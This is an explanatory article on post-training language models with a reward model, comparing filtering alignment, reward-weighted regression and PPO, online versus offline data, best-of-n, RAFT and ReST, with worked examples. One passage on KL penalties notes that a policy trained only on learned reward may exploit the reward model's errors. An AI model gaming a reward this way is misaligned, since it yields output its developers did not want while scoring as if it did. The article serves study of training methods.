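# Filtering, reward-weighted regression and PPO: offline and online ways to train a language model on a reward model

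## Learning from a reward model: the setting all three methods share

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers change how it responds to requests, relying heavily on human judgments about which responses are better. People cannot judge every response the model writes during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited number of human judgments and use it to score the rest. They then use one of several methods to update the language model based on those scores.

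Filtering alignment (FA) fine-tunes the language model only on responses that score above a threshold. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) fine-tunes on all the responses but gives the high-scoring ones more weight. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model write new responses throughout training and raises or lowers each one's probability according to its score. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) compares the three, along with a method that writes the desired score into the prompt. The paper's first version called the filtering method "MLE with filtering", after maximum likelihood estimation, the statistical name for ordinary supervised fitting, and a later version renamed it filtering alignment.

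In that comparison, FA and RWR learned from a dataset fixed before training, while PPO learned from responses generated during training. This is the usual arrangement, but both supervised methods can also use responses the model has just generated. The update rule and the source of the data are separate choices, so a comparison that changes both cannot show which one caused a difference in results.

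### The policy and the supervised loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response y of n tokens is the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

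In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated OpenAI's GPT-2 this way. The reward model gives the complete response a single score instead of scoring each token.

Before any reward model enters, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good responses. Hu and colleagues used about 100,000 of them. The loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the response, which is a sum over its tokens:

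supervised loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A training step that lowers this loss makes each token of the example more probable given the tokens before it, and makes the alternatives less probable. Tokens that the model already expects add little to the loss. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss contains no term for quality, so it treats an excellent example and a mediocre one the same way. FA and RWR both keep this loss and account for quality by choosing which examples to include and how much weight to give them.

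All three methods start from the supervised fine-tuned model. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, to measure how far later training has moved the policy from that starting point.

### The reward model

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving responses consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked people to choose between responses instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a version of this approach that later work has widely copied. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model began as a copy of a supervised fine-tuned model. The researchers replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities,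 with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y).

To train on pairs one needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for a pair in which the labeler preferred y_w is then

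pairwise loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and pushes hardest where the model had the order wrong. The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers, for example, agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

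Only the difference between the scores enters the loss. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

(r(x, y_w) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_l) + c(x)) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss, because the constant cancels. For example, scores of 1 and −1 give the same loss as scores of 101 and 99. The constant can be different for every prompt, so the comparisons determine how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be, but not their overall level. Under this loss, a score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a legal question therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states the result as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement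 device".

Rescaling the scores across the whole dataset does not remove the differences in level between prompts. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and Hu and colleagues also subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. This gives the scores a convenient zero and multiplies every gap between prompts' levels by the same factor.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the level of the scores varies from prompt to prompt in six released reward models, using HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the models' scores, but about zero percent of the variance in the human ratings of the same responses. The pairwise loss cannot be the only cause, because three of the six models learned from ratings of single responses, and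 that training does penalise a wrong level.

This variation does, however, carry some information about which prompts have good answers. On the older HelpSteer collection, where the human ratings do differ from prompt to prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30 percent of the pool. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but the average human rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also trained small reward models with and without a term for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 percent of pairs against 75.3) but picked a set that people had rated 0.118 points lower. High accuracy within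 prompts therefore doesn't guarantee good selection across them. It remains unclear whether better selection also makes a better language model, because a preliminary fine-tuning comparison of raw and mean-subtracted selection detected no difference.

Having labelers compare answers to different prompts would also determine how reward levels differ between prompts, which ordinary pairs can't show. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt. If a reward model has learned only from pairs within prompts, its scores are comparable within a prompt but not necessarily between prompts. This matters for any method that applies one threshold to responses to different prompts.

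### Reward minus drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses score as high as possible. Developers normally add a cost for moving away from the reference model, and the standard objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses the policy would write. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses, measured in nats. If the policy's responses are typically ten times as probable as they were under the reference model, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 2.3 nats needs at least 0.23 points more reward than the reference model to match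 it on the objective. β does not set a limit on the divergence, and Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to steer the divergence towards a chosen value.

Unusually for an objective in deep learning, this one has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

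Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation. For a single prompt, maximising J is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this expression equals log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The denominator is Z(x) · π_opt, so the average equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

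At the optimum, the odds between two responses to the same prompt equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). One extra point of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce, and as β grows, it approaches the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

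Adding the per-prompt constant c(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the optimal policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter for the objective, and the pairwise loss trains the reward model to get those differences right.

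Training is still necessary even though the formula for π_opt is known, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10¹¹³ possible responses to each prompt, too many to sum over. The formula therefore describes the target but gives no practical way to generate text from it. PPO approaches the target by trial and error. The losses of FA and RWR contain no KL term, but the policies they produce can still be compared with π_opt.

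### Why drift should cost something

A reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, most of them between responses from the supervised model or something close to it. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and some will be much too high. A policy trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit those errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. When Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy earned more reward but produced less natural text as they let it move further from the original model. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) shows that part of this trade-off follows from the formula for the optimal policy. In large samples from that policy, the average log-probability under the original model and the average of r/β add up to nearly a constant, so a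 sample with a higher average reward must contain text that is less likely under the original model.

The KL penalty also helps keep the policy's answers varied. The reward term alone favours a policy that gives its single top-scoring answer every time, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the KL penalty as a deterrent against that collapse as well as a way to keep outputs near the reward model's training data. The penalty can also enforce requirements that the reward leaves out. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

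Some recent methods for verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, drop the KL penalty to allow larger changes in the policy. However, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites other work in which a carefully designed KL term improved both reasoning and stability. The case for the penalty is stronger with a reward model trained on human comparisons, because a learned score probably leaves the policy more errors to exploit than a program that checks final answers.

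### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, so that we can work out by hand what each method does. The reference model usually gives the worst response, and it gives the best response 1% of the time.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −1 |
| B | 0.30 | +1 |
| C | 0.09 | +2 |
| D | 0.01 | +4 |

The mean reward of the reference model is 0.60 × (−1) + 0.30 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = −0.08.

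## Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

A developer who samples 100 responses to this prompt from the reference model can expect about 60 As, 30 Bs, 9 Cs and 1 D. Suppose training then changes the policy's probabilities to 20 percent for A, 40 for B, 25 for C and 15 for D. A new sample of 100 would contain about 15 Ds, while the old sample has only one. The developer can keep training on the old sample or draw a new one, and the terms online and offline, and on-policy and off-policy, describe these options.

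*Offline* and *online* describe when the responses are collected. Training is offline if the developer fixes the set of responses before the first update. It is online if a model writes new responses during training, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns from them. *On-policy* and *off-policy* describe who wrote the responses. A response is on-policy at a given update if the policy about to be updated wrote it. Any other response is off-policy, whether it came from a person, a different model or an earlier copy of the same policy.

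Offline and online describe a whole training run, while on-policy and off-policy describe a response at one update. The 100 responses above are on-policy at the first update, when the policy is still identical to the reference model. That update changes the policy, so the same responses are off-policy at the next one.

A ratio of two probabilities expresses how far off-policy a response is:

π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

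Here π is the current policy and μ, the behaviour policy, is the distribution the response came from. In the example, the ratio is 0.15/0.01 = 15 for D and 0.20/0.60 = 0.33 for A, so the old sample has far too few Ds and three times too many As. *COPC* (2026) uses the same ratio, token by token, to measure the mismatch between the policy in training and the one that generated the data. If the data are on-policy, every ratio is 1. For text that a person wrote, μ is unknown, so nobody can compute the ratio.

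These definitions don't depend on when responses are scored or where the prompts come from. A frozen reward model gives a stored response the same score before training as during it, so scoring late does not make offline training online. Hu and colleagues took PPO's prompts from the same roughly 100,000 examples on which they trained FA and RWR, but PPO was still online because the policy wrote new responses to them.

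### What each method usually trains on

| | FA | RWR | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | People, other models or the starting model | People, other models or the starting model | The policy, in its current or a recent state |
| When the reward model scores them | Once, before training | Once, before training | During training, after each round of writing |
| Whether new ones replace them | No | No | Yes, every round |
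| How often training uses each one | Once per pass if it scores above the threshold, otherwise never | Once per pass, with a weight that depends on its score | Once or a few times |

FA and RWR can learn from a stored collection of responses because their supervised loss, −log π(y | x), can be computed for any response, whoever wrote it. PPO, like other policy-gradient methods, estimates how a small change to the policy would alter its average reward. That average is over the policy's own responses, so PPO needs either responses from the current policy or a correction for the difference between that policy and the one that generated the responses.

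In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the stored responses came from the datasets for the supervised model and the reward model, which mixed human-written answers with text from other models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. If so, FA and RWR learned from off-policy responses from the first update onwards. However, the paper also includes generating responses in the compute used by the offline methods, so it is not entirely clear where all of the data came from.

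### Borderline cases

Training can be offline and still start on-policy when a developer samples one batch from the starting model, filters it and fine-tunes on what remains. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* to train a model on its own conversations with a teacher model, keeping only those in which it reached a correct answer. The run is offline because no new conversations are added during training, and the first update is on-policy because the policy generated the data. Filtering leaves fewer failures in the data than the policy would normally produce, but the remaining conversations are still the policy's own samples.

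*BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. This is right for a run that stays on-policy over many updates, because every update then requires new responses. But a run with only one update, on a batch sampled from the starting model, is both offline and on-policy.

A stored batch can become very old during training. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had their starting model write eight answers to each of 6,068 mathematics questions, and kept 30,215 of the answers, both correct and incorrect. They then made 800 updates on 128 answers each, about 3.4 passes over the data, so the answers were 799 updates old at the last update. Even the first update was only approximately on-policy, because the sampling settings favoured likely tokens more strongly than the policy's own probabilities do.

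Lu and colleagues argue that this mismatch may matter less for language models, since reinforcement learning usually starts from a strong model and needs to adjust only a small fraction of its parameters. But adjusting a small fraction of the parameters can still change what a model writes. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, their model's average answer grew from 25,993 tokens before this training to 39,835 after it. The finished model's typical answers were probably quite different from the ones it had learned from.

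Hu and colleagues ran PPO online, but most of its updates were slightly off-policy. In each round, the policy wrote 1,024 responses, and PPO went through them once in batches of 128, making eight updates. The first update was on-policy, but by the eighth, the policy had been updated seven times since writing the responses. The run used about 100,000 responses in total, which gives about 98 rounds and 780 updates. Only the first update in each round, or about 98 in total, was on-policy.

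Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) state in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that strictly on-policy training must collect new data after every gradient step. PPO takes several steps on each batch of data and uses the ratio of new to old probabilities to correct for the difference between the policies, which works only while the two stay close. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe PPO as "an inherently on-policy algorithm" that tolerates a little off-policy data. This is a reasonable description of PPO's design, but not every update is strictly on-policy.

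Filtering becomes online when the developer repeats it on new samples. Xiong and colleagues did this with 1,024 prompts per round and four responses per prompt. They trained on the responses they kept with the same loss as in the one-round version, changing only where the responses came from. They note that repeated filtering, like PPO, can be off-policy when it takes several steps on one round's responses. RWR was online in its original form. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) describes each round as sampling a batch from the current policy and then fitting a new policy to that batch, weighted by reward.

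Some reinforcement learning systems keep old data in a replay buffer, to which each new version of the policy adds its own samples. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classic version, in which the policy learns from everything that it and its predecessors have collected. Such a run is online because new data keep arriving, but most of the data the policy learns from are off-policy. A developer can limit the age of the data, as in some experiments in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), where the buffer keeps only responses that are at most 10 policy versions old. In *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), the training machines can load offline responses from disk alongside the ones that other machines are generating.

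With a buffer, a developer can switch from online to offline training by changing one setting. Levine and colleagues give a generic algorithm that collects S new samples in each iteration. If the developer fills the buffer in advance and sets S to zero, the algorithm becomes offline without any change to its update rule. They warn that not every method that can run this way will work well.

Asynchronous training also separates the two distinctions. One group of machines writes responses while another updates the policy, and neither waits for the other. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a language model trained this way, describes the simplest case. The first group writes the first batch with the initial weights, then writes the second batch with the same weights while the other group computes the first update. By the time training reaches the second batch, the policy has changed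 once. If the pattern continues, each later batch also comes from weights that are one update behind. The run is fully online because every update uses new responses, but after the first batch none of the data are strictly on-policy.

Some systems allow longer delays. *DORA* (2026) numbers the successive versions of the policy and sets a limit K on the gap between the version in training and the version that generated a response. A single batch can then contain responses from several versions. Even a single response can come from more than one version, because the machines generating it may receive new weights before they finish. *Magistral* (2025) roughly estimates how many versions contribute to a typical response by dividing the number of responses in progress by the number collected between weight changes. With 2,048 in progress and a change after every 1,024, the estimate is two. *Magistral*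 kept this ratio at 2 or below and made only one update per batch, so that repeated updates didn't make the data even older.

Even without any delays, the data would not be exactly on-policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) attributes part of the mismatch to numerical effects, hardware, and differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. So developers who call their data on-policy usually mean that it is close to on-policy. *Soft Policy Optimization* calls a system "approximately on-policy" when it sends new weights to the machines that generate text every few updates.

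### Different names for the same procedure

Papers agree fairly well on how to classify a single round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Cook and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both consider it a form of offline reinforcement learning. Papers disagree about what to call repeated rounds. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which is about models that generate images, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) describe alternating rounds of sampling and reward-weighted training as "an online RL method". Their version with a reward threshold is repeated filtering. Cook and colleagues also mention repeating the cycle, but they present it under offline reinforcement learning and contrast online methods with "distinct cycles of data generation and training". Lu and colleagues call the repeated version a hybrid.

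The same uncertainty applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. DPO usually uses offline data, but developers can also collect new pairs during training. *Humanline* (2025) calls its version online, although the policy writes new responses only once every 32 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues reserve "online" for new responses at every update and use "semi-online" for intervals of 5, 10 or 100 updates, so by their usage the Humanline version is semi-online. A footnote in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes methods that collect data in batches as "only partially online". *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) uses "batched on-policy" for training that makes many updates on each large collection of data.

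Other definitions merge the two distinctions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires online training to collect new experience with the latest policy before each update. Taken literally, this means that seven of the eight updates in each of Hu and colleagues' PPO rounds are not online. Levine and colleagues note that some writers use "fully off-policy" to mean offline, and that an older name for offline reinforcement learning is "batch reinforcement learning". That name is ambiguous because a method that collects a new batch after every update also learns from batches. Earlier writers therefore distinguished "pure" from "growing" batch learning, and repeated filtering would count as growing.

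Two numbers are more informative than any of these labels. The first is the number of updates between collections of new responses, which Lanchantin and colleagues call s. It is 1 in their online runs and infinite in offline training, and it was 8 in Hu and colleagues' PPO. The second is the age of the responses, counted in updates, when the policy learns from them. If training pauses while the policy generates responses, s determines their age, which ranges from zero to seven updates when s = 8. In an asynchronous system, s does not determine the age, because new responses can arrive for every update and still come from a policy several versions old.

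### What a comparison of offline FA with online PPO can show

"Offline" describes where the data come from and when they are collected, so the same loss can be used offline or online. Lanchantin and colleagues used the DPO loss throughout as they varied s from infinity down to 1. One could also apply PPO's loss to a single stored batch from the starting model, although its correction would become inaccurate as the policy moved away from that batch.

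Hu and colleagues found that online PPO did better than offline FA and RWR, but PPO differed from them in both its loss and its data. PPO may have done better because it lowers the probability of bad responses as well as raising that of good ones, because it trains the model on its own recent responses, or for both reasons. Their fourth method, which writes the desired score into the prompt, used the same stored dataset as FA and RWR and did about as well as PPO, so offline data alone can't explain why FA and RWR scored lower.

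Cook and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. They compared one round of filtered fine-tuning with online training by GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They concluded that online reinforcement learning was much more effective. But GRPO also learned from failed conversations, which the filter had removed from the offline dataset. To measure the effect of online data on its own, they would also have needed a run that repeated the filtering on new conversations.

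## Filtering alignment: training only on responses that score above a threshold

Filtering alignment makes one change to supervised fine-tuning. A response adds to the loss only if its reward exceeds a threshold t:

filtering loss = −log π(y | x) if r(x, y) > t, and 0 otherwise

A rejected response has zero loss whatever probability the policy gives it, so it does not affect the update. Developers can therefore delete rejected responses before training and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest.

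In filtering alignment, developers collect responses, score them with the reward model, normalise the scores, discard every response at or below a threshold t, and fine-tune the supervised model on the rest. Hu and colleagues normalised the scores to a mean of zero and set t to 0, which kept every response that scored above the dataset's average. A threshold set this way is relative to the data. If the developers added many excellent responses, the average would rise and some responses that had passed would fail.

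The filtering loss lowers the probability of a bad response only indirectly, when the accepted responses take probability from it. This helps keep training stable because the filtering loss cannot go below zero. A loss that directly penalizes the log-probability of bad responses has no lower bound, since the log of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes this point and adds that, without negative examples, the policy stays closer to the distribution its data came from, which limits its progress before it needs new samples.

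### What an exact fit produces

Let μ(y | x) again be the distribution that the stored responses came from, and let P(x) be the probability that a response from μ passes the threshold. If the policy could fit the accepted data exactly, it would become

π_FA(y | x) = μ(y | x) / P(x) if r(x, y) > t, and 0 otherwise

The filtering loss is minimized by π_FA, the data distribution restricted to responses that score above the threshold and rescaled to sum to one. Dividing the average filtering loss for a prompt by P(x), which does not depend on the policy, gives the average of −log π(y | x) over responses drawn from π_FA. That average equals KL(π_FA ‖ π) plus a term that does not depend on the policy, so it is lowest when π equals π_FA.

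In the four-response example, suppose the data come from the reference model and t = 0. The filter rejects A and keeps 40 percent of the samples. Dividing the other probabilities by 0.4 gives 0.75 for B, 0.225 for C and 0.025 for D. The mean reward rises from −0.08 to 0.75 × 1 + 0.225 × 2 + 0.025 × 4 = 1.30. Each surviving response becomes 2.5 times as probable, so the KL divergence from the reference model is log 2.5 = −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. In general, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the distribution that supplied the data is −log P(x). If people or other models wrote the responses, this is the divergence from the distribution of their responses, not from the reference model.

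D scores 3 points higher than B, but B is still 30 times as likely, as it was under the reference model, because the filter ignores differences in reward among responses that pass. This loses no information when the reward has only two values, as in the experiment by Cook and colleagues, where a conversation earned 1 if the model reached a valid solution and 0 otherwise. But the filter discards much of the information in a reward model's continuous scores.

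Real training only approximates this result. A sample of 100 responses from the reference model has a 37 percent chance of containing no D, in which case filtering cannot teach the policy to write it. Many datasets also hold only one response per prompt, so a policy that fit the data exactly would just memorise that response. Developers hope the policy will instead learn what the accepted responses have in common and apply it to new prompts.

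### One threshold for all prompts, or the best response to each

Using a single threshold for all prompts assumes that a score of 1 means the same thing on each of them. However, training a reward model only on pairs of responses to the same prompt does not make its scores comparable across prompts.

Suppose two prompts have the same four responses with the same probabilities as in the example, but the reward model's scores are 2 points higher on the first prompt and 3 points lower on the second. A to D then score 1, 3, 4 and 6 on the first prompt and −4, −2, −1 and 1 on the second. A developer samples 100 responses to each and sets t = 0. All 100 responses to the first prompt pass, including about 60 As, but only about one response to the second does. Almost all of the resulting dataset therefore comes from the first prompt, and more than half of it is A, the worst response. Subtracting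 the overall mean of −0.58 from every score doesn't help, because the same responses are above it.

One remedy is to compare each response only with others to the same prompt. In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Adding a constant to a prompt's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which one the developer keeps. Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RAFT* (2023) that ranking makes their method less sensitive to the scale of the reward. They treat each prompt separately partly because reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

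Best-of-n has its own drawbacks. It needs several responses to every prompt, which many stored datasets lack. It keeps one response even when all n are bad, whereas a threshold can drop the prompt. It also ignores differences in score between prompts, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found sometimes carry information.

The two rules also produce different distributions. If F is the probability that a single sample from the reference model scores no higher than a given response, then the winner of n independent samples scores no higher with probability F^n. For n = 4, the winner is A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The winner is A or B with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so it is B with probability 0.527. The table below applies both rules to the original example.

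| Rule | Samples kept | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Reward above 0 | 40% | 0 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Reward above 1.5 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Best of 4 | 25% | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Best of 8 | 12.5% | 0.017 | 0.414 | 0.492 | 0.077 | 1.69 | 1.07 |

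Best-of-4 multiplies the probability of D by 3.9 and that of B by 1.8, so unlike the threshold, it favours better responses among the good ones. It still sometimes selects A. In this example, it achieves nearly the same reward as a threshold of 0 with a little over half the divergence.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model as

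log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from replacing each response by its percentile u, the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. The percentile of a random response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while that of the best of n responses has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 2.50 nats for n = 32.

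The table, however, shows 0.52 nats for n = 4, because the derivation assumes that percentiles form a continuous scale, which they don't with only four responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, assuming that no two responses to a prompt have the same reward and that the number of possible responses is finite.

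Beirami and colleagues also show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 32 and δ equal to one in a million, that is about 0.002 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for long texts, where any particular wording is improbable. It is a poor estimate when the best response is already likely enough to appear several times among the n samples. In their example of two equally likely responses, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of the better response, but the formula keeps growing with n. Prompts that call for "yes" or "no" come close to this case.

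These figures describe the selected responses. A model fine-tuned on those responses may end up closer to the reference model than they are, or equally far from it but with a different distribution.

### Repeating the filter

After an exact fit at t = 0, the policy in the example writes only B, C and D. If it generates new responses and the developer applies the same threshold, all of them pass. The policy already matches their distribution, so a second round changes nothing. In practice one round of fine-tuning leaves some probability on A, so repeating the filter can still help, but the gains shrink as fewer responses fail.

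To improve the policy further, the developer has to raise the threshold. At 1.5, the filter rejects B, and the policy becomes 0.9 C and 0.1 D. Filtering the reference model's responses at 1.5 would have led to the same distribution, but it would have taken more samples per accepted response, because only 10 percent of the reference model's responses pass, compared with 25 percent of the filtered policy's. A third round with a threshold of 3 would keep only D, which by then makes up 10 percent of the policy's responses, compared with 1 percent of the reference model's.

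Best-of-n gets stricter without any adjustment, because each round ranks the responses of a better policy. If the policy fits the selected responses exactly, two rounds of best-of-4 give the same distribution as one round of best-of-16, since raising F to the fourth power twice gives F¹⁶. Repeating the process indefinitely would put all the probability on D.

### RAFT and ReST

Dong and colleagues built RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) on repeated best-of-n. They were concerned about coverage, the extent to which a dataset contains the responses a better policy would give. A fixed dataset is unlikely to have good coverage because there are so many possible responses, so they had the model generate new data as it improved. In each round, the current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model picks the best response to each prompt, and the model trains on those responses.

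The main RAFT experiment used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Each round used 2,048 prompts and made two passes over the selected responses. The supervised model started with a mean reward of 0.772 on held-out prompts. RAFT with K = 32 raised it to 2.294, compared with 2.077 for the PPO run chosen as the baseline. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better, was 4.03 for RAFT and 4.16 for PPO, both worse than the supervised model's 3.78. On 100 prompts, human evaluators preferred RAFT's answer to the PPO baseline's 66 times, preferred PPO's 14 times and called 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's answer 44 times and PPO's 32 times, with 24 ties.

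The two methods differed in more than the algorithm. Full PPO training did not fit in the available memory, so Dong and colleagues used LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model. They also tried only three KL penalties and two learning rates for PPO. The result shows that filtering could compete with a modestly tuned PPO in 2023. Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and added GRPO.

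Larger values of K gave higher rewards, but with diminishing returns. With the same sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, K = 8, 16 and 32 led to final rewards of 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329. Training also fell short of an exact fit. At a temperature of 1, the best of 8 responses from the starting model had a mean reward of 2.48. An exact fit would match that after one round, but the RAFT model with K = 8 finished at 2.143 after many. The two figures may come from different prompts or sampling settings, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is large.

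RAFT can also penalize drift from the reference model. Before ranking, the developer subtracts β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from each response's reward, so a response that is much more likely under the current model than under the reference model needs a higher score to be selected. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029 and kept the model closer to its starting point. Perplexity hardly changed, and Dong and colleagues concluded that the penalty was optional.

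The responses can come from a different model than the one being trained. When Dong and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on its own selected responses, its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.210. Training it on responses selected during the LLaMA run raised the reward to 0.739. Off-policy data probably worked better than on-policy data here because the smaller model rarely wrote responses as good as those of the larger LLaMA model.

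Reinforced self-training (ReST), which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), repeats the filter with rising thresholds. In the Grow step, developers sample many responses to each prompt from the current policy and add them to the dataset. In the Improve step, they fine-tune the policy on the responses that score above a threshold. They can repeat the Improve step several times on the same responses, raising the threshold each time, before another Grow step replaces the data. Reusing the responses means that each round of training requires less generation. Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation and reported better translations according to both automatic metrics and human raters.

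The data do not change within one Grow step, so if training fit the filtered data exactly, only the last and highest threshold would determine the policy. Training is not exact, so the lower thresholds are useful: they let the policy learn from many acceptable responses before it trains on the few that pass the highest threshold.

A successor, ReST-EM, applied the approach to mathematics and programming. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) reports large gains in the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt, but notes that this share may stay below the share it could solve at least once given many attempts.

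### Filtering as a lower bound on the acceptance rate

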